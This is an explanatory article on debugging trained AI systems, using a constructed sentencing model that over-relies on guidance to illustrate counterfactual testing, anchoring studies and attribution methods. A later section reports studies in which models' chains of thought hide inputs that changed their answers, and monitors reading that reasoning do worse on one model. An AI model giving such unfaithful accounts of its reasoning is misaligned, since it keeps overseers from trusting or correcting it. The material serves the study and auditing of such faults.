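# Debugging a trained AI system: finding and correcting the source of its errors

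## What it means to debug a trained system

Debugging a trained AI system means finding out why it gives a wrong or harmful output and changing whatever is responsible. The term comes from ordinary software, where a programmer wrote every rule the machine follows and can find the line at fault. A trained system has no such line because its behaviour comes from a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numbers a computer adjusted step by step until the outputs fitted a collection of examples. Nobody chose those numbers or wrote down what any of them is for.

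Transparency researchers try to make up for this. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) describes the field's goal as understanding the mechanisms behind a system's behaviour and, at its most ambitious, building tools that reveal the system's whole process for thinking and acting. The textbook chapter *Explainability* cites a 2020 study in which debugging was by far the most common reason for wanting an explanation of a model. The chapter's examples of faults include an object detector that misses cows in unusual places and a hiring tool that automatically rejects women.

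### The parts of a trained system

An engineer who wants to explain an output can examine five things. The *inputs* are whatever the system receives for one case, such as a question and any accompanying documents. The *weights* are the numbers learned in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they stay the same from one case to the next. The *activations* are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output, and they differ with every input. The *training data* are the examples from which the system learned its weights, and the *training objective* is the formula that scored each attempt during training and so determined which way the weights moved.

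Programmers usually debug in four steps: they reproduce the failure, locate its cause, repair it and run the tests again. All four are possible with a trained network, but some are much easier than others.

Reproducing a failure is the easy step. The same weights and input give the same activations, so an engineer who has kept both and fixed any randomness in how the model picks its words can replay the failure as often as she likes. However, most methods for looking inside a network require its weights, as Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, and the companies that own the most powerful models often keep those weights private.

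Locating the source of an error is much harder. A programmer can pause a program and read variables whose names describe their contents, but an engineer who pauses a network finds thousands of unnamed numbers. This lack of labels also makes repair harder. Someone who edits a function in ordinary code can search for every place that calls it, whereas a single weight may contribute to many unrelated outputs. Retraining the whole model instead is expensive and liable to have other unexpected results, according to Orgad and colleagues.

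Retesting requires right answers, and many tasks, such as criminal sentencing, have no agreed list of them. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (2026) tests how well language models follow long rulebooks. In its US federal sentencing cases, models have to give only the offence level, a number between 2 and 43 that follows from the rulebook. The test leaves out the sentence itself because a sentence can also reflect the judge's discretion.

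### A constructed case

Suppose that a model recommends prison sentences. This is a constructed case, with numbers simple enough to check by hand, and it describes no real product. The model receives the facts of an offence together with a guidance document, which recommends a sentence length. The facts warrant *f* = 24 months. The guidance recommends *g* = 60. The model outputs

*f* + *w*(*g* − *f*),

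where *w* is the fraction of the distance from 24 to 60 that the output travels. In this model *w* = 5/6, so the output is 24 + 30 = 54 months. The designers wanted *w* = 1/3, which gives 24 + 12 = 36. The defendant faces a recommendation 18 months longer than anyone intended.

In three more runs, the model outputs 24 when given only the facts, 60 when given only the guidance, and 40 when given neither. The 40 is a fallback figure from training.

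The quantity *w* summarises what the model does and is not one of the network's weights. The number 5/6 need not be stored anywhere in the model's files. It may be the joint effect of millions of weights, and in a real model it would probably vary from case to case.

This is over-reliance, even though the designers supplied the guidance for the model to use, because the guidance affects the output more than they intended. It adds 30 months, of which 12 are legitimate and 18 are excess. Deleting the document would not fix the error, because the model would then output 24 months, 12 below the intended figure.

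The size of the error also depends on the case, since it equals (5/6 − 1/3)(*g* − *f*), or half the gap between the guidance and the facts. When the two agree, the error is zero for any value of *w*. A tester could run the model on a thousand cases in which the guidance fit the facts and find nothing wrong. Researchers who study people's reliance on AI advice face the same difficulty. They often count how frequently people accept the advice, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that this count cannot distinguish a person who relied on the advice from one who already agreed with it.

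### How courts separate use from reliance

American courts have had to draw this line for human judges. Federal sentencing guidelines were binding until *United States v. Booker* (2005). In that case, the jury's verdict supported a sentence of 210 to 262 months for a drug offence, but the judge found further facts on his own that raised the guidelines' minimum to 360 months, which is the sentence he imposed. The U.S. Supreme Court held that binding guidelines of this sort violated the right to a jury trial, and it struck out the provision that made them mandatory. Since then the guidelines have been "effectively advisory", which means a court must consider the recommended range but may depart from it in light of the other aims that Congress set down.

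Judges must still consider the guidelines range first, and a judge who ignored the guidelines would err. The National Law Review's *2025 Update to the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) describes the procedure in force since November 2025, in which the court calculates the advisory range and then weighs all the statutory factors. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026), calls the guidelines the "starting point and anchor" for every federal sentence.

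A judge can also err in the other direction without treating the guidelines as binding. In *Nelson v. United States* (2009), the trial judge had said that the guideline sentence was the reasonable one unless there was a good reason to think otherwise. The appeals court accepted this because he knew that the guidelines were only advisory. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed because a sentencing judge may not presume that the guideline range is reasonable. The model in the constructed case has a similar fault, since it can depart from 60 months and does, but only by 6 months.

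The best-known ruling on software in sentencing is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting, though he denied taking part in it. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten by a method its maker keeps secret. The trial judge cited the high scores, among other reasons, when he ruled out probation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to continue seeing such scores. However, the scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports that contain the scores must also carry a written warning about the tool's weaknesses, such as its secret method and the studies that question its treatment of minority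 offenders. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may *consider* COMPAS but not *rely* on it, a distinction she thought the majority had blurred.

It is hard to know which of the two a judge has done. The trial judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that without the score the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the higher court accepted this. He may have been right, but nobody could test it, since a judge cannot sentence the same man again with no memory of the score. *State v. Loomis*, a comment on the ruling in the *Harvard Law Review*, doubts that warnings help much, because they do not indicate how far to discount a score, and people tend to anchor on a number once they have seen it, often without noticing. The model is easier to test, because an engineer can remove the guidance and run the same case again. Without the guidance, the answer is 24.

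### Where the cause may lie

An output of 54 could come from quite different faults, each needing a different repair. The model may weigh the guidance at 5/6, as stipulated. It may instead misread the facts as warranting 48 months and weigh the guidance at 1/2, which gives 48 + 6 = 54. Or it may weigh the guidance at the intended 1/3, but someone has supplied a document that recommends 114 months, which gives 24 + 30 = 54.

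The simplest possibility is that the document was wrong. Suppose a clerk attached an outdated version, and the current one recommends 30 months. With the current version, the model outputs 29 months instead of the intended 26. The visible error falls from 18 months to 3, and an engineer might well consider the problem fixed. But *w* is still 5/6, so the next case with a wide gap between guidance and facts will produce another large error.

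If the document is correct, the fault may lie in the relation that the network has learned, and the engineer will want to find the weights or activations through which the guidance influences the output. But the network learned that relation from its training data. Suppose that in past cases like this one, five in six judges imposed the recommended 60 months and one in six imposed 24. The average sentence is then 5/6 × 60 + 1/6 × 24 = 54 months. A model that learned to predict the average would show exactly the observed behaviour, having copied its over-reliance from the judges. Real records could teach a similar relation. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, 51.5% of federal sentences in fiscal 2025 were within the guideline range, up from 41.9% in 2022. These figures don't separate the judges who followed the range from those who reached the same sentence by their own reasoning,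 and a model that learns from the sentences alone cannot distinguish them either.

The model's predictions depend on the training objective as well as the data. The average is the best prediction only if the objective penalises the square of each error. If it penalises the absolute size of each error, the best prediction is the median, which here is 60. A model trained on the same records would then follow the guidance completely.

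Nobody may ever have specified the right behaviour, and in that case no change to the network can settle what it should be. In the constructed case, the designers clearly want *w* = 1/3. Real designers are more likely to have written something like "take the guidance into account", which fits 1/3 and arguably 5/6 as well. *Booker* requires consideration, *Nelson* forbids a presumption, and *Loomis* bars the risk score from settling the matter, but none of these court decisions gives a number.

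These causes overlap. The weight of 5/6 is the immediate cause of the 54 months, and the training cases caused the weight. An engineer who corrects the weight but later retrains the model on the same records should expect the fault to return. *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System* (Moore, Gill and colleagues, 2025) notes that the public might demand to know both which factors and weights a system uses and why it uses them, which means an account of how it was trained.

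### The argument for transparency

Most of the methods in this field rest on the hope that seeing inside a system will let engineers debug it without guessing. Orgad and colleagues describe the goal as finding the components responsible for an unwanted behaviour, fixing those, and leaving everything else as it was, though they say this is "not yet fully practical". The argument for this approach depends on four premises, and evidence can count for or against each.

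1. The error has a source that someone can locate, whether in the inputs, inside the network or in the training data.
2. The available tools find that source.
3. Engineers can change it without damage elsewhere.
4. They can check that the repair worked.

The first premise is not obviously true. In the constructed case, a single number describes the fault, but the network may produce that number through many redundant routes, so blocking one changes little.

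The second could fail even where the first holds, because a tool may return a plausible story instead of the cause. Evans and colleagues distinguish a *rationalising* explanation, which gives reasons to accept the output, from a *process* explanation, which describes how the system arrived at it. "The offence was serious and the guidance supports a long sentence" is a respectable reason for 54 months, but it doesn't help an engineer find out why the system chose that number, because the system would give much the same reason for 36.

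To illustrate the third and fourth premises, suppose a crude patch subtracts 18 months from every recommendation. It turns 54 into 36 and passes any test that only repeats the original complaint. But for a defendant whose facts and guidance both warrant 24 months, the unpatched model correctly gives 24 and the patched one gives 6. To guard against such failures, Orgad and colleagues offer a checklist that requires a repair to hit its target without degrading other abilities, hold up when the setting varies, and beat standard alternatives such as rewording the instructions. They say much published work does not meet these requirements. At a 2025 workshop on making the field's findings usable, 21.8% of submitted papers were marked as insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

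### Models that people can read

Some argue that nobody should have to debug an opaque network when decisions are this serious. In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that courts should presume in favour of *interpretable* models, meaning those whose calculations a person can follow from start to finish. They distinguish these from *explainable* systems, which come with an account constructed afterwards that may not match what the model did, and from *transparent* ones, which have a published formula that may still be too complicated to understand.

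Garrett and Rudin call it a myth that readable models are less accurate, which is the usual objection to them. Their example is the prediction of reoffending. COMPAS reportedly uses up to 137 inputs, yet researchers matched its accuracy with a one-sentence rule: predict a new arrest within two years if the person has more than three prior crimes, or is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. Anyone who objects to the use of sex or age can immediately see that the rule uses both.

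They also argue that criminal justice data are full of errors, and that people who cannot follow a model's calculation cannot catch the errors that pass through it. A federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the source code of a program for analysing mixed DNA samples. Concerns about the program's accuracy came to light, and it went out of use.

This is persuasive for the kind of problem the evidence comes from, where a model computes a score from a table of a few known facts about a person. *Explainability* is more cautious about the general case. People can read a linear model only if it has few terms, and practitioners usually expect readable models to be less accurate on many problems, or at least harder to build. Nobody has yet built a model that a person can follow in full and that can also process free text, such as a case file and a guidance document, as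 a large language model does.

A partial substitute is to write down the readable formula *f* + *w*(*g* − *f*), with *w* = 1/3, and have the language model only estimate *f* from the file. (Concept bottleneck models build a similar division into the network itself.) This would help if the estimate of *f* were sound. But if the language model has also seen the guidance, its estimate may drift towards 60. If it reports 48 instead of 24, the formula gives 48 + 4 = 52, even though the visible weight is still the approved 1/3.

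Readable weights can also mislead when inputs are correlated. Imagine a scorecard with three inputs: the facts, the guidance, and the usual past sentence for the charge. The guidance is 60, and because past judges mostly followed it, the usual sentence is also 60. The scorecard starts from 24, adds 1/3 of the distance to the guidance, and adds 1/2 of the distance to the usual sentence, which gives 24 + 12 + 18 = 54. A reviewer who looks up the weight on the guidance finds the 1/3 that the designers asked for, and she gets 1/3 again if she tests it by changing the guidance alone. She sees the full 5/6 only if she changes both 60s together.

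## Measuring how far an output depends on a suspected input

A reviewer can run a *counterfactual test* by changing one input, such as a figure in the case file, holding the rest fixed, and comparing the two recommendations. The test doesn't require access to the network's weights, so anyone who can submit enough cases to the model can run it, including a defence lawyer or an outside auditor.

### How the test works

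The engineer starts with *matched inputs*. She copies the case file and edits one figure in the guidance document, from 60 months to 30, leaving everything else as it was, down to the order of the documents. The output falls from 54 months to 29. Dividing the change in the output by the change in the guidance gives the slope:

(54 − 29) / (60 − 30) = 25/30 = 5/6.

This is *w*, which she has measured without examining the network's internals. The same edit distinguishes three faults that could each have produced 54 months. If the model weighs the guidance at 5/6, its output drops to 29 months. If it misreads the facts as warranting 48 months and weighs the guidance at 1/2, its output drops only to 39. If the weight was right but someone had supplied a document recommending 114 months, replacing that figure with 30 would give 26.

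She could also delete the document, which gives an output of 24 months. Deletion is a blunter test because it removes an official-looking document along with the number, and a model might respond to either. Or she could leave the guidance at 60 and edit the facts, making the offence serious enough to warrant 36 months instead of 24. The output then rises only from 54 to 56, because the model gives too much weight to the guidance and too little to the facts.

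Real language models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same file might produce 51 months on one run and 58 on the next, and the engineer needs *repeated sampling*. Suppose the outputs have a standard deviation of 6 months and she runs each version of the file 100 times. Each average then has a standard error of 0.6 months (6/√100), the difference between the averages has a standard error of about 0.85, and the slope has a standard error of 0.85/30, or 0.028. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.78 to 0.89, which is far above the designers' 1/3.

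That interval applies only to one defendant's file. Running the same file another thousand times would narrow the interval, but she would learn nothing about other defendants. To learn how the model treats guidance in general, she needs to run many different files and count each one as a single observation, no matter how many times she ran it.

She also needs an *irrelevant control input*. Suppose she gives the file a docket number of 60 and then changes it to 30. The constructed model still outputs 54. If the output had moved, she would have suspected that any number in the file pulls the sentence towards it, and that the authority of the guidance matters little. Psychologists call this pull *anchoring*. *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models* (Owusu and Feldman, 2026) tested for it in six small models. Each model was asked 50 factual questions in three forms: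 alone, after a statement that a slot machine had stopped on a low number, and after the same statement with a high number. The slot machine numbers affected the models' answers least where the original answer was confident, and it made no detectable difference whether that answer was correct. A tester should therefore include cases on which the model is unsure, since testing only confident ones may make it look steadier than it is.

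The engineer should report an effect size with its interval. With enough runs, almost any input will have a statistically significant effect, so finding that "the guidance affects the sentence" is almost useless. In the constructed case, the designers intended the guidance to affect the sentence with a slope of 1/3, and they need to know that the slope is 5/6. If several inputs tend to vary together, as the guidance and the usual past sentence did on the scorecard, the engineer should change them jointly as well as one at a time. Dividing the joint effect between them requires another method, such as Shapley values.

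### Why ordinary accuracy hides the fault

Suppose the developers test the model on 100 cases. The guidance equals the proper sentence in 95 of them and is 36 months too high in the other five. The model is exactly right in the 95 cases and 30 months too harsh in the five, so its average error is 1.5 months. Most developers would be pleased with that, but the model would have been right in the 95 cases whatever the value of *w*.

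Cases with a small gap between the guidance and the proper sentence are hardly more informative. If *d* is the gap in months for each case and the outputs scatter by 6 months as before, the standard error of an estimate of *w* is 6/√(Σ*d*²). A hundred cases with a one-month gap give a standard error of 0.6, which is too large to distinguish 5/6 from 1/3. A single case with a 36-month gap gives a standard error of 1/6. Because the gap is squared, that one case is as informative as 1,296 cases with a one-month gap. Waiting for such cases to turn up in ordinary use is slow, so it is better to construct them.

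Matched pairs also let the tester measure the slope without knowing what sentence anybody deserved. The proper sentence *f* cancels out when one output is subtracted from the other, leaving *w* times the change in guidance. An accuracy test needs correct answers to compare against, and if the developers use the sentences that past judges imposed, the model that best copied those judges' over-reliance will get the highest score.

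Familiar test questions can mislead in a similar way. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns choices and probabilities for other software to use instead of writing text. In one classic problem, the model must judge whether a person is more likely to hold a certain job, or to hold that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can never be more likely than the first. Jev answered the original problem correctly in all 500 attempts. On an adapted version that tests the same rule, it was wrong in all 500, with a reported confidence of about 95%.

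### Dice, earlier scores and the order of evidence

In the best-known experiment on irrelevant numbers in sentencing, Englich and colleagues (2006) had experienced legal professionals throw two dice before choosing a sentence. The average sentence was 5.28 months when the dice totaled 3 and 7.81 months when they totaled 9.

Imperatrice and colleagues applied the same idea to Jev between 30 September and 5 October 2026. Every request gave the sum of two dice, then described the same shoplifting case. Jev rated the appropriate sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, 500 times for each sum from 2 to 12. Its average was 6.248 months after a 3 and 6.550 after a 9, a difference of 0.302 months, or about nine days (95% interval 0.287 to 0.318). For the human professionals the difference was 2.53 months, or about eleven weeks.

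Jev did much better than the lawyers here, though the dice should not have affected its sentences at all. The interval is narrow because the same case was run thousands of times, and a different case might give a different figure. The sentences are also averages weighted by Jev's probabilities, so its most probable answer may never have changed, despite the nine-day shift. The average sentence fell as the dice rose from 2 to 4, and increased only from 5 onwards. Jev's reported confidence never exceeded 18% in this task. If Owusu and Feldman's result carries over to a model of this kind, an anchor should have the most effect when confidence is this low.

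An earlier score can influence an AI grader. Companies often use one language model to score text written by another, and when a revised text is scored again, the grader's input may still include the earlier score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note. The note presented the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text.

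Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when the note was present. The average grade fell by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 (interval 0.36 to 0.46) and by 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet (0.25 to 1.14). Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's grades barely changed. Claude's interval is so wide because Kapetanovic and colleagues calculated the uncertainty from the 20 texts rather than from the 185,271 valid scores.

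They did not test a version of the note with an irrelevant number in place of the score, so they cannot say which part of the note caused the damage. In a further experiment, they told GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores on one summarising task. This warning reduced the rise in the grade for each extra point in the earlier score from 0.27 points to almost exactly zero. However, the presence of the note still lowered the grade by 0.46 points, slightly more than the 0.43 points without the warning. An engineer who varied only the number would have missed this and concluded that the warning worked. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the fall to 0.63 points.

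The warning worked better on another task, in which GPT-4.1 sorted business messages into three compliance categories and the note contained a wrong label. Accuracy fell by 7.8 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and did not fall at all with the warning. Because the same warning can remove the effect on one task and not on another, it needs to be tested on each new task.

Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, found the same unreliability in criminal cases. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 simplified versions of six real Polish cases, each with one passage of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, and asked them to rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. They varied the order of the two passages and whether the model had to give a provisional rating after the first. Neither should affect the final rating, since the evidence is the same.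 The table gives the raw averages, with those of Polish lawyers and lay people who had rated the same cases in an earlier study.

| Rise in guilt rating when the incriminating evidence came last | Final rating only | Provisional rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.2 is clearly the steadiest of the three. Bessis and colleagues then tried to remove the remaining order effect by changing the instructions. They told the models to act as an impartial legal expert, to reason slowly and carefully, or to be ready to justify the rating from the case file. Telling the models to reason carefully reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points but had no detectable effect on GPT-5.2's. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased its order effect by 0.39 points. No prompt removed the effect in either model.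 Bessis and colleagues did not try prompts that make the model write out its reasoning, so these results don't rule out that remedy.

A counterfactual test can also show that an input has too little effect. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) gave a ChatGPT model real police reports of common low-level offences and had it write more than 140,000 legal memos. They were looking for racial bias but found that the model recommended prosecution by default, even when the evidence was minimal, the report described a clear constitutional violation, or the prompt asked for the defence's point of view. In the constructed case, this would correspond to a much too flat slope on the facts.

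Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, varied two inputs at once. They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions differed in whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, while the judges did the opposite. Law students in the same experiment had behaved like GPT-4o. Prompts urging the model to decide more like a human judge did not work.

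### Whether the model's own account can replace the test

This testing is laborious, and many models already write out their reasoning before they answer. If that *chain of thought* reliably showed what influenced the answer, an engineer could read it instead of running the experiments.

Researchers plant hints to test whether a model's chain of thought mentions an input that changed its answer. They ask a question, then ask it again with an added line such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure". If the answer switches to B, the hint probably had an effect, and they check whether the chain of thought mentions it. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies a strict version of this test, keeping only cases in which the model was wrong without the hint, gave the hinted answer with it, and never mentioned it.

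Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that models often fail this check. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), the models frequently based their answers on a hint that their reasoning left out. Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with six kinds of hint on models trained specifically to reason. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that these models disclosed a hint in well under 20% of the cases where they had used it. Training that rewarded correct answers raised the disclosure rate at first, but it soon levelled off. Chen and colleagues concluded that reading the reasoning can catch bad behaviour but cannot rule it out.

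The counterfactual test can also be applied to a model's reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) inserted mistakes into a model's chain of thought, or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same despite the mistakes, the model probably didn't use that reasoning to produce it. They found that models varied widely in how much they depended on their reasoning, and that larger, more capable models seemed to depend on it less.

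Even if a model mentions an input, the mention doesn't show how much the input affected the answer. In the constructed case, the model could truthfully write that it had considered the guidance whether *w* was 1/3 or 5/6. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, and selected the answers that followed those preferences. They then counted how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer, rather than just mentioning the user's views.

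Every model recorded the decision less often when the information came from a software tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when it was a raw document, such as an email chain, than when it was a plain summary. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in one model to 77 in another, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it. A sentencing tool would probably receive its guidance as a raw document fetched by software, which is the least favourable combination. However, the experiment used preferences rather than numbers, and nobody seems to have repeated it with a recommended sentence.

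Explanations that a model writes after its verdict may be worse. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five small models compare pairs of summaries and explain which was better. In most of the experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases of each other by the same AI system, and only their labels changed. Even when the verdict stayed the same, a misleading label led to a heavily rewritten explanation. In two of the models, the new explanation often used language that suited the label. The paper gives no confidence intervals, and its measure of rewriting depends on the scoring software, so the exact sizes of these effects deserve little weight.

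Tapwal and colleagues tested a remedy in which models wrote down evidence for each criterion, with quotations, and then scored the summaries from those notes alone. When the researchers corrected a misleading label afterwards, these models changed their verdict 5 to 22% of the time, compared with 76 to 85% for models that gave a verdict straight away. A sentencing model might likewise have to settle on a reading of the facts before it receives any guidance.

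The best argument for trusting a chain of thought is that some problems are too hard to solve without one. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. But a capable network can move a number five-sixths of the way towards another without any written working, so the argument is weakest for faults such as over-reliance on guidance.

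Recent models may also need to write out less of their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in which a second model reads Astra's chain of thought and tries to work out, among other things, whether a planted change influenced the answer. The second model did worse with Astra than with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Where Astra wrote at length, most of the difference disappeared. It persisted in two sets of tests, one of them on health questions that came with a patient's opinion. There the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change. Yet Astra's final answers to the health questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) of the model that these results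 underline the need for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

Other companies have reported related problems. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning was still legible but that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessors. Anthropic's audits consistently found some unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in more powerful models, so the problem does not always grow with capability. None of the three companies published a full set of faithfulness tests, and Davies and Bearman found the companies' methods too different to compare directly.

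An engineer should still read the chain of thought. If it contains "the guidance recommends 60, so I will stay close to that", the guidance is an excellent candidate for her first experiment. If it doesn't mention the guidance, she has learned very little and still has to run the experiment.

### What a measured slope leaves open

The dice experiment is unusual because any dependence is improper. For most inputs, someone has to decide how much dependence is right, since the test can't determine that. Whether GPT-4o follows precedent too closely, for example, depends on whether you think judges should simply apply the law as they find it or also respond to the person in front of them. Even the graders' dependence on earlier scores can be defended, because nobody told them the scores were random, and a genuine earlier score would often be useful.

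The test also cannot show where in the model the dependence arises. Suppose a second model gives the guidance the intended weight of 1/3, but its estimate of what the facts warrant drifts towards the guidance, as it could with the readable formula. Here the estimate moves three-quarters of the way from 24 months to the guidance. With guidance of 60, the estimate is 51, and adding a third of the remaining 9 months gives an output of 54. With guidance of 30, the estimate is 28.5 and the output is 28.5 + 0.5 = 29. The two models give the same output for any value of the guidance, because the second model's total dependence on it is 3/4 + (1/3 × 1/4) = 5/6.

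Editing the guidance and comparing sentences cannot distinguish the two models, yet they need different repairs. In the original model, the engineer has to reduce the weight on the guidance. In the second, that weight is already correct, and she has to stop the guidance from influencing how the model reads the facts. To find out which model she has, she needs to know whether the network's internal estimate of the facts is 24 or 51. This requires looking at its activations, perhaps with a tool such as a natural language autoencoder, which translates them into text.

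## Assigning shares of an output to the inputs

A counterfactual test is efficient once an engineer suspects a particular input. But a case file may contain hundreds of passages, and she cannot edit each one, let alone every combination. *Attribution* methods score each input for its part in producing a single output, so she can begin with the highest-scoring inputs. Researchers developed most of these methods for image classifiers and models of tabular data, and later adapted them to language models.

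### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. In the constructed case the output equals *f*/6 + 5*g*/6, so the gradient is 5/6 for the guidance and 1/6 for the facts. Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass through a network yields them for every input.

Gradients can also mislead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a very small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input does, then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the input doesn't matter, but the output would drop to 0 if the input were 0.

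Their remedy is *integrated gradients*. The engineer picks a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, adding up the gradients on the way. The share of input *i* is

(*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα,

where *F* is the model, *x* the real input, *x*′ the baseline and α the fraction of the distance travelled. The shares always add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called *completeness*. In practice 20 to 300 gradient calculations approximate the integral, and completeness provides a check: if the shares don't add up, the engineer needs more steps.

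Suppose she chooses a baseline of 40 months for both inputs, which gives an output of 40. The constructed model is linear, so the gradients are the same at every point between the baseline and the actual inputs. The guidance gets (60 − 40) × 5/6 = +16.7 months and the facts get (24 − 40) × 1/6 = −2.7. The total is 14, the difference between the actual output of 54 and the baseline output of 40.

A language model, however, converts each word or piece of a word into a long list of numbers, so it doesn't receive "60" as a quantity. Most points on the line between a baseline and the list for "60" correspond to no word. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all zeros for text. They concede that this isn't a valid input, though it worked well in their experiments.

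"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" also requires that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same shares. That is reasonable if the aim is to divide responsibility among inputs. But it means that integrated gradients, like the counterfactual test, cannot be used to distinguish a model that overweights the guidance from one whose reading of the facts is biased towards it.

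Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only their method, integrated gradients, satisfies a short list of such requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023). That paper gives four revised lists that only integrated gradients satisfies. This uniqueness is less useful than it sounds, because none of the requirements ensures that the shares will answer an engineer's question.

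### Shapley values and their relatives

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to model inputs under the name SHAP. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each arrives, and averages over every possible order of arrival:

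φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

Here *n* is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that excludes *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. The fraction in front is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*.

Two inputs can arrive in only two orders. If the guidance arrives first, the output rises from 40 to 60, then falls to 54 when the facts are added. If the facts arrive first, it falls from 40 to 24, then rises to 54 when the guidance is added. The guidance contributes +20 months in the first order and +30 in the second, an average of +25. The facts contribute −6 and −16, an average of −11. These shares also add up to 14.

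Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of shares, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must add up to the output, a missing input must get nothing, and an input's share must not shrink when its contribution grows. Computing the values exactly is slow because *n* inputs form 2ⁿ sets. Twenty inputs would require more than a million runs, so practical versions sample the sets. Most models also cannot run with inputs missing, so SHAP averages over the values that the missing inputs might take. The usual shortcuts for that average assume that the inputs are independent, and some assume that the model is linear. The independence assumption is false here because sentencing guidance depends on the facts of the offence.

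LIME, an older method, makes many altered copies of a case and fits a simple linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Lundberg and Lee found weights that make this procedure return Shapley values. LIME's own weights, chosen by rule of thumb, do not produce Shapley values. *Banzhaf values* use the same comparisons as Shapley values but give every set *S* equal weight. With two inputs, the two methods give the same values, so the guidance again gets +25. With three or more, they can differ, and the Banzhaf values may not add up to the output.

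### What an absent input means

The Shapley share of the guidance is more than eight months larger than its share under integrated gradients. The difference arises because the first Shapley calculation removed the document from the file, while integrated gradients left both inputs in place and changed their values. If the Shapley calculation instead sets an absent input to 40 months, it gives the same shares as integrated gradients, +16.7 and −2.7. Other baselines give other shares. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a model with the intended *w* of 1/3 and the same outputs when an input is missing.

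| Meaning of "absent" | Share of guidance | Share of facts | Share of guidance if *w* were 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing from the file | +25 | −11 | +16 |
| Set to 40 months | +16.7 | −2.7 | +6.7 |
| Set to 24 months | +30 | 0 | +12 |
| Set to 0 months | +50 | +4 | +20 |

Every row correctly compares 54 months with some alternative, but only the third row isolates the fault. Its alternative is guidance that agrees with the facts, and the guidance's share in the faulty model exceeds its share in the intended model by all 18 excess months. In the first row, that gap is only nine months. The other nine are in the share of the facts, which is −11 instead of the intended model's −20. An engineer can choose the baseline of 24 only if she already knows what sentence the facts warrant.

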